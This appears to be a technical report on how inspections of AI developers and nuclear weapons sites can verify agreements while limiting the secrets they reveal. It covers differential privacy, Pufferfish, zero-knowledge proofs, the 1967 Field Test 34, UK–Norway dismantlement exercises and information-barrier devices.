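$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

At ε = 0.1, the verdict is right only 52.5 per cent of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin.

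The definition also limits soundness. If a violation involves only one protected record, the probability of an alarm at a cheating site is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability of a false alarm at an honest one. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and ε = 0.1, an inspection can catch at most 5.5 per cent of such violations.

| ε | Randomised verdict is right | A 10% belief can rise to | Most violations caught with 5% false alarms |
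|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 11% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 14% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% | 37% |
| 3 | 95% | 69% | 95% |

No row combines strong privacy with a reliable verdict. Repeating the question doesn't help much. Twenty verdicts at ε = 0.1 add up to a total ε of 2, and their majority is right about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for a single verdict at ε = 2.

Noise distorts the result much less when the inspector needs only a total. Changing one job changes a count of jobs by at most one, so at ε = 0.1 the host can protect each job by adding an error of about 10. In a log of 10,000 jobs, this hardly affects an estimate of how many were training runs. But it would also hide a single forbidden run, because the noise protects every job. Differential privacy for individual jobs therefore poorly suits an agreement that caps the size of any one training run.

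Combining verdicts can work better than adding noise to them. Randomised response at ε = 0.1 lowers the limit on leakage to 0.07 bits per verdict, or about 26,000 bits a year. The limit is 365 bits a year if the device instead gives one exact verdict a day. That verdict is "no" if any of the day's 1,000 jobs broke the rule. Issa and colleagues find more generally that adding noise separately to each output performs poorly by their measure, and that rounding outputs to coarser values does better.

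### Facts about a whole dataset

Differential privacy protects single records, but researchers designed it to let people learn facts about the whole database. Kasiviswanathan and Smith give the example of a study that links smoking to lung disease. An insurer reads it and raises Alice's premium because she smokes. The insurer would have done so whether or not the study included Alice, so the study has revealed something about her without violating differential privacy.

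The same problem affects an AI developer's secrets. Suppose a publisher's archive contains 10,000 articles, and an inspection protects each document in the training data at ε = 0.1. For a group of records, ε grows in proportion to the group's size, so it is 1,000 for the whole archive. An inspector could learn with near certainty that the developer used the archive, while learning almost nothing about whether it used any particular article. The guarantee is even harder to apply to a model's architecture, which has no obvious division into records. The host could treat the whole design as one record, but then any output would have to be almost equally likely for every possible design.

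**Pufferfish** is a more general definition that lets the host specify what to protect. The host lists the possible secrets, the pairs that an inspector should be unable to tell apart, and a set of beliefs that the inspector might hold. For each pair of secrets $s_i$ and $s_j$, each belief $\pi$ in the set and each output $x$, the method has to satisfy

$$\Pr[M(\text{data}) = x \mid s_i, \pi] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(\text{data}) = x \mid s_j, \pi]$$

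The secrets can be facts such as "the developer used this archive" and "the developer did not use it". As with differential privacy, the inspector's odds can change by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, but the guarantee applies only to inspectors whose beliefs are in the host's set.

For example, suppose the host tells the inspector whether a hall's power use passed a certain level that day. The host assumes that this happens on 60 per cent of days in military halls and 50 per cent of days in civilian ones. Under that assumption, the answer satisfies Pufferfish at ε = 0.22 without added noise, because it is only weakly connected to military work. A "yes" raises the inspector's belief that the hall does military work from 10 per cent to 12 per cent. But if the inspector knows from other sources that the true figures are 95 per cent for military halls and 5 per cent for civilian ones,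 the same "yes" raises that belief from 10 per cent to 68 per cent. The host can't solve this by including every possible belief in its set because, as Kasiviswanathan and Smith explain, no method that reveals anything useful can limit the change from prior to posterior for all priors.

Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020), in *Attribute Privacy*, apply Pufferfish to trade secrets and other facts about whole datasets. They distinguish between a property of one dataset and a property of the process that produced it. For an AI developer, the first might be the share of medical text in one training set, and the second might be the recipe it uses to mix data for all its models. They warn that deleting the sensitive column isn't enough, because other columns may be correlated with it. Their practical methods add noise according to how strong those correlations are, so the host needs a good model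 of them. Chen (2022), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, tested related methods against an attack that infers such properties. The methods made the attack less effective and kept the outputs much more useful than group differential privacy did.

Another weakness of Pufferfish is that its guarantees can fail when inspections are repeated. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaks nothing about a secret when used once but can reveal the entire database when used twice. In a data centre, the host would take the real log of a hall and invent a second log. If the hall does military work, the invented log describes a civilian hall, and vice versa. The inspector receives both, always with the military log first. Seeing the two logs once doesn't change the odds that the hall is military. On the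 next visit, the host shows the same real log with a newly invented one, and the inspector can tell which log is real because it hasn't changed.

Bai and colleagues admit the example is artificial. They propose building Pufferfish methods from differentially private ones, with ε adjusted for the correlations in the data, so that total leakage again grows in proportion to the number of uses. An inspection trial that relies on Pufferfish should include at least two visits to a facility whose secrets haven't changed.

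### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Kassaras and Maglaras (2020), in *ZKPs*, explain the idea with a well-known story about a cave whose tunnel forms a loop, with a locked door at the far end. Peggy wants to prove to Victor that she knows the password to the door without telling him what it is. She enters the loop by the left or right branch while Victor isn't looking, and he then calls out the branch he wants her to come back by. She can always do this if she knows the password, but has only a 50 per cent chance each time if she doesn't. Her chance of succeeding 20 times in a row without the password is about one in a million.

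Victor could film the exchange, but he could make an identical film with someone who doesn't know the password if they agreed beforehand which branches he would call. Since he could make the film without Peggy, it can't contain any information about the password.

Cryptographers turn this into a definition by replacing the faked film with a program called a simulator. The simulator doesn't have the secret. It receives the statement, $s$, and everything the verifier already knows, $z$. A proof is zero-knowledge if, for every verifier $V^*$, including one that breaks the rules, there is an efficient simulator $S$ such that

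$$\text{View}_{V^*}(s,z) \approx S(s,z)$$

The left-hand side is everything the verifier receives during a real proof of a true statement, plus the verifier's own random choices. The symbol ≈ means no efficient test can tell the two sides apart. Including $z$ makes the guarantee hold whatever the inspector knows beforehand, and also when the inspector sees several proofs in sequence. According to Lindell's tutorial *How To Simulate It* (2017), the same idea underlies the standard definitions of secure encryption and of joint computation on private data. Physicists have also adapted it to measurements of nuclear warheads.

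For the cap on training, the host could prove from its records that a run used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. The inspector would not see the number of chips, the length of the run or the efficiency of the hardware, which the ordinary calculation reveals. But the inspector does learn that the statement is true, and the simulator receives this fact too. If the inspector can keep requesting proofs with different caps, each answer can halve the possible range of the total. Twenty perfect proofs would narrow it by a factor of about a million. The host therefore has to limit the number and choice of questions as well as hide the reasoning behind each answer. It also has to consider what a refusal would reveal, since the inspector can guess that some hall does military work if the host can't prove that none does.

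The statement being proved may itself contain secrets. A proof that "this model, with 80 layers, produced this output" reveals the number of layers to anyone who reads the statement. The guarantee also covers only the messages in the mathematical model, because those are all the simulator has to imitate. An inspector may learn more if a proof takes longer for a larger network, or if the computer draws more power while handling certain data.

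Even a sound proof about a log doesn't show that the log describes what happened in the building, or that the host has no other building. Kassaras and Maglaras also point out that one popular family of proofs depends on secret starting values, and anyone who keeps a copy of them can forge proofs. They mention a mathematical error in one published scheme that could have let attackers create unlimited amounts of a digital currency.

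The other obstacle is the time it takes to compute proofs. Rinberg and colleagues report that proofs for models on the scale of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, take hundreds to thousands of seconds per word fragment. At 500 seconds each, proving one response of 1,000 fragments would take nearly six days. Dong is right that a host can use cryptography to prove things about a model without revealing its weights, but at these speeds the host could do so for only small samples of what a large model does.

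### Matching guarantees to secrets

| Secret | Most suitable guarantee | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A limit on the number of possible outputs | Equipment with a fast connection, or long responses from the model |
| Architecture and training methods | Zero-knowledge proofs, with a limit on questions | Details in the statement, and signals such as timing |
| Training data | Differential privacy for single records, and attribute privacy for facts about the whole | Correlations that the host didn't expect |
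| Military uses | Zero-knowledge proofs of statements unrelated to military work | Anything that inspectors can see or measure around the device |

The limit on outputs protects weights by a wide margin. To protect architecture, the host could combine the two methods in the table by giving one zero-knowledge verdict a day. A year of verdicts would then reveal at most 365 bits, compared with 100,000 bits for the full description, although a short list of well-chosen questions could still uncover a valuable trick.

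Limiting how much information an inspection outputs does little to protect a secret that takes only one bit to reveal, such as whether a site does military work. Differential privacy can hide one hall's activity within a total for many halls, but it can't hide whether the site does a large amount of military work. A zero-knowledge proof about the size of a training run reveals nothing about military work beyond what its verdict reveals, but it can't hide what inspectors see on their way to the machine that checks the proof.

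## Trial inspections of weapons sites and how their leakage was counted

The most direct way to measure what people notice during a visit is to hold a practice inspection and have someone list every secret exposed to the inspectors. The United States did this in 1967, when it rehearsed a Soviet inspection of its nuclear weapons plants. British, Norwegian and American teams have since practised protecting secrets during such visits, but their published accounts include far fewer counts of what was exposed.

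### Field Test 34

In the 1960s, the United States offered to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000. Each country would get the uranium by destroying nuclear weapons while the other's inspectors watched. American officials wanted to know how many secrets the inspectors would learn, and whether they could tell real weapons from fakes. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) is the final report of Field Test 34, which tested both questions at four working plants.

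The trial ran from June to October 1967. Workers at Pantex, in Texas, took the weapons apart and burned the explosives. The plutonium went to Rocky Flats in Colorado, the uranium to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and most of the remaining parts to Paducah in Kentucky. Twenty-six inspectors followed the material from plant to plant in teams of two or four, but could not watch the disassembly. All had some experience with nuclear weapons or chemistry, and all but one were serving military officers.

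The inspectors examined 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes, in four identical batches of ten real weapons and eight fakes. The organisers used four designs of fake. An altered practice bomb would look too empty once inspectors opened an access door. An artillery shell would give the wrong reading on a gamma-ray instrument, and a bomb with steel ballast in place of a main component would look wrong on an X-ray. The organisers expected the last design, made from the warhead of a Hawk anti-aircraft missile, to fool everyone.

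The organisers counted leakage using classification specialists, officials trained to recognise secret facts about weapons. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, sent these specialists to every inspection to list each classified fact that inspectors could have learned. This work took about 28 person-months, according to the Commission's internal memorandum *Project Cloud Gap* (1967).

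The teams worked at four levels of access, each of which included everything allowed at the level below.

| Access level | What inspectors could add | Secrets exposed | Correct calls | Real weapons called real | Fakes called fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look at, weigh and measure the outside | 34 | 48% | 85% | 3% |
| 2 | Look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 41 | 68% | 90% | 40% |
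| 3 | Take photographs and use neutron and gamma-ray instruments | 60 | 75% | 92% | 53% |
| 4 | Study X-ray plates | 112 | 80% | 95% | 62% |

The overall share of correct calls overstates how well the Level 1 inspectors did. Ten of the 18 weapons in each batch were real, so someone who called every weapon real without looking would have been right 56 per cent of the time, and the Level 1 teams were right less often than that. When they called a weapon fake, they were right about one time in seven, compared with nine times in ten at Level 4.

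The last two columns separate completeness from soundness. Completeness was high throughout, partly because inspectors had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason not to. Nearly all the benefit of greater access was in soundness, and that benefit depended on which fakes the organisers built. They designed the fakes expecting inspectors to catch none at Level 1, a quarter at Level 2, half at Level 3 and three-quarters at Level 4. Inspectors might have accepted all four fakes if each had been a copy of the missile warhead, but might have rejected four practice bombs as soon as a door was opened.

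### The price of each level of access

A count gives every secret equal weight, so after the trial the organisers asked anonymous weapons experts to score the information each level revealed about each weapon by its value to a foreign country. The scale had no fixed unit. The mean scores were 8.6 for Level 1, 18.1 for Level 2, 27.4 for Level 3 and 97.2 for Level 4. The experts also scored an untested fifth level, in which inspectors would watch the whole disassembly, take measurements and collect samples. Its mean score was 445.2, raised by a few experts who gave extremely high scores.

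Subtracting each level from the next shows what each step cost and what it bought.

| Step | Extra secrets exposed | Extra value, by the experts' scores | Extra correct calls | Extra secrets per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 to 2 | 7 | 9.5 | 20 points | 0.35 |
| Level 2 to 3 | 19 | 9.3 | 7 points | 2.7 |
| Level 3 to 4 | 52 | 69.8 | 5 points | 10.4 |

On these figures, X-rays revealed far more secrets for each point of accuracy they added than open doors and Geiger counters did. Moving from Level 3 to Level 4 exposed about 30 times as many extra secrets per point of accuracy as moving from Level 1 to Level 2.

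The evidence is much better for the first of these steps than for the last. The agency's analysts found a significant difference in accuracy between Levels 1 and 2, but little between Levels 3 and 4. With X-rays, the two-person teams improved from 61 to 83 per cent, while the four-person teams fell from 89 to 78 per cent. It is hard to see why X-rays would make a larger team worse, so the average gain of 5 points may be mostly chance.

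A separate paper exercise suggests that X-rays can help more than this. Five three-person teams from the weapons laboratories received the data from each level and judged for themselves which weapons were real. The share of fakes they caught stayed at 23 per cent from Level 2 to Level 3, then rose to 58 per cent when they had the X-ray data. They also identified every weapon correctly at the untested fifth level, although some said they were only 99 per cent sure that the real weapons would explode with full force. By the experts' scores, inspections at that level would have revealed more than four times as much sensitive information as those at Level 4.

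Practice also makes it harder to compare the access levels. Inspectors dealt with the same types of weapon repeatedly, and the first group's average time per weapon fell from 26 minutes in its first batch to 16 in its second. The agency concluded that learning on the job considerably affected how many secrets the teams picked up, especially when they reached a higher access level after working at a lower one. Some of the apparent effect of access is therefore probably due to experience. A new trial could reduce this problem by giving each team only one access level or by changing the order of the levels.

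### Where the secrets came from

The specialists also recorded which part of the inspection exposed each secret. The last row of the table below is the agency's later estimate for a plant built specially for inspections.

| Part of the inspection | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tours of the four plants | 21 | 21 | 22 | 22 |
| Examining the weapons | 2 | 4 | 6 | 58 |
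| Watching explosives burn | 4 | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| Disposal of other parts | 3 | 8 | 17 | 17 |
| Analysing uranium and plutonium | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **34** | **41** | **60** | **112** |
| **Estimate for a special plant** | **1** | **3** | **5** | **59** |

At Level 1, inspectors could learn ten times as many secrets by touring the buildings as by examining the weapons. Tools and fixtures made to hold a particular component revealed its size and shape. Staff treated the empty containers used to ship weapon cores as unclassified when no weapon was near, but inspectors correctly worked out the cores' dimensions from them, and also deduced that some weapons used gas to boost the explosion.

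Only two of the 19 additional secrets exposed at Level 3 came from examining the weapons. The rest came mainly from looking into boxes of explosives before the burning and from seeing dismantled parts up close, while inspectors judged the weapons largely by examining them. The organisers had bundled several permissions into one level, and most of the extra leakage came from permissions that probably did little to help inspectors judge the weapons. If a trial varied one permission at a time, the parties could identify and drop those that expose secrets without improving the check.

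One team collected a tiny sample of radioactive material from a work area that the plant had routinely cleaned. Laboratory analysis of the sample revealed classified information. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that inspectors could carry out such samples as dust on their shoes or clothes without an escort noticing. An observer who lists only what inspectors can see would miss this kind of leak, because the secret is learned only when the sample is analysed after the visit.

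For all these totals, the organisers made no attempt to hide secrets about the test weapons or how workers dismantled them, because they wanted to find out how much an inspection would reveal. They did hide the plants' other work behind curtains and plastic sheets, so the totals leave out whatever an inspector might otherwise have learned about that work.

The estimates in the last row assume much better protection. Workers would use universal tools that fit any weapon, cover revealing features on the outside, melt or crush the leftover parts, and blend the uranium to hide its original composition. The total would fall by 97 per cent at Level 1, from 34 to 1, but only by 47 per cent at Level 4, from 112 to 59. These measures work well on tools, containers and debris, which inspectors don't need to reach their verdict. They can't hide the 58 secrets that inspectors learn by X-raying weapons,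 because the check itself consists of taking those X-rays.

Nobody tested these estimates. If they are right, and if accuracy stayed the same, moving from Level 1 to Level 2 in a special plant would expose only two more secrets and raise the share of correct calls by 20 percentage points. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission staff would probably still have objected, because they thought even a portable Geiger counter revealed "extremely sensitive weapon design information", particularly about thermonuclear weapons.

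### From exposure to learning

The totals include repeats. If inspectors could learn a fact from a container at one plant and a tool at another, the specialists counted it twice. Without repeats, the lowest level of access exposed 33 secrets and the highest exposed 60. From the lowest level to the highest, the number of separate secrets exposed rose by a factor of 1.8, total exposures by a factor of 3.3 and the experts' scores by a factor of 11.

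The number of separate secrets is the better starting point for a measure based on changes in belief, because an inspector who is already sure of a fact learns almost nothing by seeing it again. But a repeat can still inform an inspector who missed the fact or saw it unclearly the first time.

Inspectors also do not necessarily learn everything they are exposed to. Analysts searched the inspectors' notes, sketches and photographs and found, on average, 56 per cent of the secrets that the specialists had listed. The share was about 51 per cent at the two lower levels and 61 per cent at the two higher ones, where inspectors had Polaroid cameras. It was 51 per cent for two-person teams and 61 per cent for four-person teams.

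The agency's report calls a secret "detected" if it appeared in the records, whether or not the inspector knew it was secret. The analysts' count therefore shows how much the teams could have taken home for others to study. It leaves out anything an inspector remembered without writing down, and it doesn't show how much the inspectors understood.

A foreign intelligence service would probably have captured more than 56 per cent. The same inspectors recorded about 79 per cent of the ordinary data about the weapons their forms asked for, and usually had as much time as they wanted. The agency concluded that their skill, rather than the inspection method, limited what they collected. It recommended that future teams include someone experienced in judging which design facts matter to a foreign country. A trial that used amateurs and reported only what they captured would make an inspection look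 safer than it is.

The trial can't show how much the inspectors' beliefs changed, because nobody recorded what they believed beforehand. The inspectors were American officers who had just spent ten days in training, which included a refresher on US weapon design and on which facts were secret. They may already have known many of the 60 secrets. A Soviet team would have begun with different knowledge, and a team from a country without nuclear weapons would have known much less.

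The experts scored the information twice, once for a country like the Soviet Union and once for a country without nuclear weapons, such as Sweden. They thought the Soviet Union would gain more from X-rays than from neutron and gamma-ray readings, since X-rays could confirm its intelligence estimates and show how American designs differed from its own. They thought the neutron and gamma-ray readings would be more useful to the country without weapons, because knowing which materials a weapon contains would help a beginner more than fine details of the design.

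The scores also explain why the experts and the Commission's staff disagreed about Geiger counters. When the experts ranked only the new information at each level, they put Level 2 last for both kinds of country. The agency inferred that they expected any foreign observer to already know roughly where the radioactive material was. The Commission's staff judged how secret the information was, without subtracting what a rival already knew. The experts' approach is closer to the definition of leakage used for AI inspections, but its accuracy depends on how well they guessed what the other side knew. The experts also saw value to a foreign government in some unclassified facts, such as those learned from a close look at the outside of several weapons, so a count of classified facts can miss part of the leakage.

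Weapon designers tended to score design features highly, while intelligence specialists favoured facts that an enemy could use to defeat a weapon. At Level 1, for example, inspectors could work out the frequency of the radar that triggered a weapon by measuring an antenna on the weapon's exterior. The mean score therefore depends on how many experts of each kind the organisers invite.

Staff at the Commission doubted that the trial had been worth holding. They had expected few surprises and said afterwards that it had given them no reason to change their minds. They pointed out that the US government had already decided it didn't matter whether the destroyed weapons were real, as long as the agreed amount of uranium and plutonium was transferred. The agency concluded instead that planners can't anticipate every problem. It recommended that Americans hold another trial, with the actual plants,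 weapons and procedures, before any foreign inspector arrived. The staff may well have predicted the kinds of secret that would leak, but nobody could have worked out the 56 per cent figure or the poor results at Level 1 without running the trial.

### Managed access in Norway and Britain

Norway and the United Kingdom began working together in 2007 on how a country without nuclear weapons could help check that another country was dismantling its weapons. *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010) describes a familiarisation visit in December 2008 and a full exercise in June 2009, both in Norway. To avoid spreading real weapons knowledge, the two countries swapped roles. Norway played the host, an imaginary nuclear power called Torland that had promised to dismantle ten bombs. British experts played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons, and followed one bomb through dismantlement.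 The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

Unlike the organisers in 1967, the host protected its secrets with managed access. Inspectors handed over their phones and watches, simulated changing into clothes supplied by the host, and passed a metal-detector search. Inside, guards escorted them, covers hid sensitive objects, and markings showed where they could not go. The host supplied and operated all the equipment in the secure area. It also issued numbered notepads, which it collected and read before the inspectors left. An information barrier checked the sealed containers four times and showed only a coloured light.

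The inspectors finished highly confident that they had kept track of the bomb throughout, and the host was highly confident that the visit had not harmed its national security. But the host reached its conclusion by judgment, without a list of exposed secrets. The two governments acknowledged "obvious weaknesses" in the host's security. Host staff were sometimes outnumbered, so some inspectors had the chance to take measurements unsupervised. The governments also recommended developing a metric for confidence and trust, if possible, before countries discuss these further.

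The organisers could have scored part of the leakage. The bomb and the laboratory were imaginary, so the organisers knew every true answer, and the host had the inspectors' notes each day. They could have questioned the inspectors afterwards to cover what they remembered. Such a score would also have helped with a risk that the two governments identified, that individually harmless answers may become sensitive when combined. The governments suggested that a host agree to requests only in principle until it has seen all of them, but this is difficult during a real visit. The inspectors in Norway kept asking for more than the two sides had agreed, and the host had to decide on these requests as they came.

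The host's control of the equipment keeps hidden recorders out, but it also makes cheating easier. In Field Test 34, inspectors checked uranium and plutonium in the plants' own laboratories, where staff secretly altered instruments or swapped materials in 187 of the 504 operations. The inspectors caught seven of these, or 4 per cent, mostly because equipment broke down or a technician made a mistake. A final team of three professional scientists caught none of the 12 attempts to deceive it. The agency recommended that inspectors have complete control of the laboratory, but a host worried about leakage would refuse that.

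In December 2010, the partners moved to a site of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, and the British became the hosts. The planners told them to put security first and to respond to requests rather than offer help. The UK-Norway Initiative's report on this exercise, *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative*, describes how the hosts refused to provide building plans, location readings, details of how the weapon containers were built, or the timetable for moving weapons. Only four of the Norwegian inspectors could enter the storage building at a time, for at most 75 minutes. They lost much of that time putting on protective clothing, because the hosts had counted the changing area as part of the building.

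The inspectors completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results. They could not tell how someone might smuggle material out of the building, or judge whether the proposed seals and radiation detector would work on a container whose construction was secret. This fits the pattern in Field Test 34, where less access meant weaker checks. But the exercise can't be compared directly with the one in 2009, because the countries had swapped roles, the inspectors had a different job, and the planners had told the hosts to behave differently.

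The account of the 2010 exercise includes no count of leakage, so it doesn't show whether the stricter rules protected more secrets than the earlier, more lenient ones or only frustrated the inspectors. Some of the rules had little to do with secrets. Fire and explosives regulations limited how many people could enter the building, although the hosts admitted that smaller groups were also easier to watch. Organizers of a trial could identify such rules by asking the host to write down which secret each rule protects.

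The initiative then ran exercises for students with King's College London, completing six by April 2015. The students came from six countries, including Egypt, Russia and South Africa. Norway and the United Kingdom report in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) that the researchers varied the technical information and human factors that might affect the inspectors' assessment. The researchers used questionnaires, interviews and group discussions, and recorded reactions during the exercises. They studied confidence, which they defined as a judgment based on evidence, and trust, which they defined as positive expectations about the other side's intentions. The same questionnaires could measure leakage if they asked inspectors what they believed about the host's secrets before and after the visit, but the two governments mention no such questions.

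They conclude that a country can admit foreign inspectors to sensitive sites without compromising national security. The exercises make this plausible, but they are weak evidence for it because many of the sites were mock-ups, the partners were friendly, and no published count supports the claim. The UK–Norway exercises did not count the secrets they protected, and Field Test 34 made its count without protecting the secrets. No one has yet measured how much managed access reduces leakage. The closest figure is the agency's untested estimate that good protection could cut exposures from 34 to 1.

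The United States and Britain held their own exercise in 2010 and 2011. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how American experts played the inspectors from one imaginary country and British experts played the hosts from another. The two sides negotiated which instruments to use and then how to use them, before a final visit to check the dismantling of a British warhead within the game. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) lists the exercise among several joint ones, including familiarisation events at Burghfield in England and at Pantex, where inspectors had examined the weapons in 1967.

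The negotiations showed that a dispute over leakage can begin with the inspectors' secrets. Before using an instrument, inspectors want to check that the host hasn't tampered with it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, which quotes from the review, the inspectors didn't expect to have to justify these checks. The hosts wanted an equal say, partly because a badly run check could make an honest country fail. The inspectors found the hosts' questions intrusive, and the hosts began to doubt that the inspectors wanted to cooperate. Full answers might have revealed which kinds of tampering the inspectors could detect. Counting only the host's losses in a trial would leave out what the inspectors reveal, as well as any extra access a host grants to calm an argument.

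### Records of known breaches

Governments also rehearsed inspections at chemical plants while they negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993. The Convention created a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency does similar work at civil nuclear sites. Both routinely handle company and state secrets, so their records of confidentiality breaches might seem to measure leakage from real inspections rather than exercises.

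Records of breaches can't provide a rate of leakage, however complete they are, because inspectors can learn a great deal without breaking any rules. In Field Test 34, teams at the highest level had 112 chances to learn a secret while doing what the organisers allowed, so a register of breaches would have been empty.

A record also includes only the breaches that someone discovers. A host would struggle to trace a layout that an inspector remembers and describes at home, or dust carried out on a shoe. If the chance of discovering any one leak is 5 per cent, an inspectorate that has had 20 leaks still has a 36 per cent chance of a clean record. Hosts may also keep quiet about leaks they find, because a complaint confirms that the information was genuine. A rise in recorded breaches could therefore mean that inspectors have become careless or that investigators have become better at catching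 them.

Known cases are more useful as examples. A single confirmed leak through a stolen file or a talkative employee shows that the route exists, and the organisers of a trial can then test it.

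## Laboratory tests of information barriers and zero-knowledge measurement

A host can't control everything an inspector notices inside a building, but it can decide beforehand what an instrument will display. Physicists have tested two ways of doing this for nuclear warheads, using stand-ins for the warheads themselves. An information barrier measures something secret and displays only a verdict. In zero-knowledge measurement, the host sets up the test so that the instrument never records the secret.

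### The UK–Norway information barrier

Plutonium's isotopes, forms of the element with different masses, emit gamma rays at different energies. A detector outside a sealed container can therefore estimate the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 inside, which is high in weapons-grade plutonium. The exact ratio in a warhead may be secret, so Britain and Norway designed a device that shows only whether the ratio is above an agreed threshold.

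The detector sends its readings to a control unit. Reistad's *Disarmament Verification* describes the signal at this point as a mix of classified and unclassified information, which the barrier has to separate. Software finds each isotope's peaks, estimates the ratio from them and compares it with the threshold. The inspector sees only a coloured light. Høibråten's *NWS and NNWS* (2011) says that in the first version, green meant that the container held the declared material and red meant that it did not.

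A light with two colours reveals at most one bit per measurement, but repeated measurements can reveal more. Each reading contains random error, so an item close to the threshold will sometimes show green and sometimes red. If 84 out of 100 measurements are green, the inspector can infer that the true ratio is above the threshold by about the typical size of the error. An item far above the threshold would show green every time and reveal much less. The host therefore has a reason to limit the number of measurements, while the inspector wants more to reduce mistakes.

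The two countries designed the barrier together, and each built a prototype from ordinary commercial components. They began with radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium so that the engineers could discuss every technical problem freely, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*. They wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in assembly code, which is much closer to the processor's own instructions, to find out which version a suspicious partner could check more easily.

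The barrier's first field test was the 2009 exercise in Norway, where it gave the right answer in all four measurements. This is weak evidence of reliability, because a device that passed genuine items only half the time would still pass four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. All four measurements were of the declared item, so the exercise did not test how often the barrier would pass a fake.

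In 2012, the team tested a plutonium version of the information barrier at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on samples of a few hundred grams with a range of isotope ratios. They then changed the device to make it more accurate and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. Norway and the United Kingdom say they used the results to estimate how often the barrier would wrongly pass or fail an item in a laboratory, but their 2015 account doesn't give the error rates.

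Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK*, later reanalysed gamma-ray data from the barrier's development. Their preliminary results showed discrepancies in how the software fitted the peaks, and they concluded that its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. They could check the method because the two countries had published the algorithm. Publishing it did not expose the host's secrets, which were in the measurements rather than the method. An AI inspection device could be open to outside checks in the same way.

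These tests measured accuracy. The organisers could also have measured leakage by giving the used device to a team of experts and asking them to recover the hidden ratio.

### Double trust

An information barrier has to satisfy both the host and the inspector. The host fears that the device will store or transmit its secrets, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show a passing result. MacArthur (2001), describing an earlier barrier for Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, wrote that such a device must protect the classified measurements and convince the inspectors that its output truly represents those measurements. The UK Ministry of Defence sets the same standard for all inspection equipment. Both sides must accept that the equipment cannot acquire sensitive information and can perform only its agreed tasks.

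Measures that reassure one side tend to worry the other. An inspector would like to take the device apart after the measurement to check for tampering, but by then it may contain the host's secrets. Taking it apart beforehand is safer for the host, but gives the host time to swap the device before the measurement. In the 2009 exercise, the teams only pretended to check that the host's equipment was genuine.

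Random selection partly solves this problem. Suppose the host supplies ten identical units. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes five others home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one unit, the inspector has only a 10 per cent chance of using it for the measurement. Rigging more units makes cheating less likely to succeed, because the inspector will probably dismantle one of them. The host can also examine a random sample for hidden memory or transmitters.

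British and Norwegian teams tried this procedure in the 2010 exercise, though on container seals rather than information barriers. Mykkeltveit (2012), in *Semiannual Technical Summary*, reports that the inspectors chose two sets of seals from those the host offered. They took one set away and tested it to destruction. Host staff carried the other into the storage building in a clear plastic bag, which the inspectors were supposed to keep in sight. The selection worked, but both sides lost sight of the seals at some points. If a host could swap the chosen seals during such a gap, the random choice would offer no protection.

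The calculation also assumes that the inspector can recognise a rigged unit after dismantling it. If the inspector cannot, the host can rig all ten and succeed every time. This is a serious problem with electronics, because a chip can work normally in every test and change its behaviour only when it receives a secret signal. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, write that almost thirty years of research had produced no widely accepted information barrier, largely because developers struggled to prove that a device has no hidden switches or side channels.

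One prototype information barrier uses the 6502, a processor from the 1970s with only about 4,200 transistors, each large enough to examine. Its designers could hardly have planned for it to inspect warheads, so it is very unlikely to contain a trapdoor for that purpose. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a simpler barrier, with no software or programmable parts. Its circuit counts neutrons that arrive within agreed time intervals. In a laboratory test, it reliably distinguished depleted uranium from the highly enriched uranium it was supposed to match. This simple design requires both sides to fix the intervals, the measuring time and the statistical test in advance.

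### Measuring without recording the secret

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid most of these problems by comparing two objects without taking a readable picture of either. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues set out the method's steps and tested the central one in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016).

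The inspector has one warhead known to be genuine, called the reference, and wants to know whether others match it. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead to a row of detectors. Thick or dense parts stop more neutrons, so the detectors behind them count fewer. The pattern of counts is like an X-ray picture and would reveal the design.

To prevent this, the host privately exposes each detector to neutrons beforehand, giving it as many counts as the warhead will block. If the warhead is genuine, every detector then ends at the same total, which is the number a detector starting from zero would record with nothing in the way. With an agreed total of 1,200, the counts might be as follows.

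| Position of the detector | Counts loaded beforehand | Counts added through an honest warhead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a dense part | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Behind a light part | 500 | 700 | 1,200 |
| Behind empty space | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The inspector sees only the last column, which is the same for every possible design. The measurement meets the definition of zero-knowledge used for digital proofs, because the inspector could have written down the same list of 1,200s without visiting the site.

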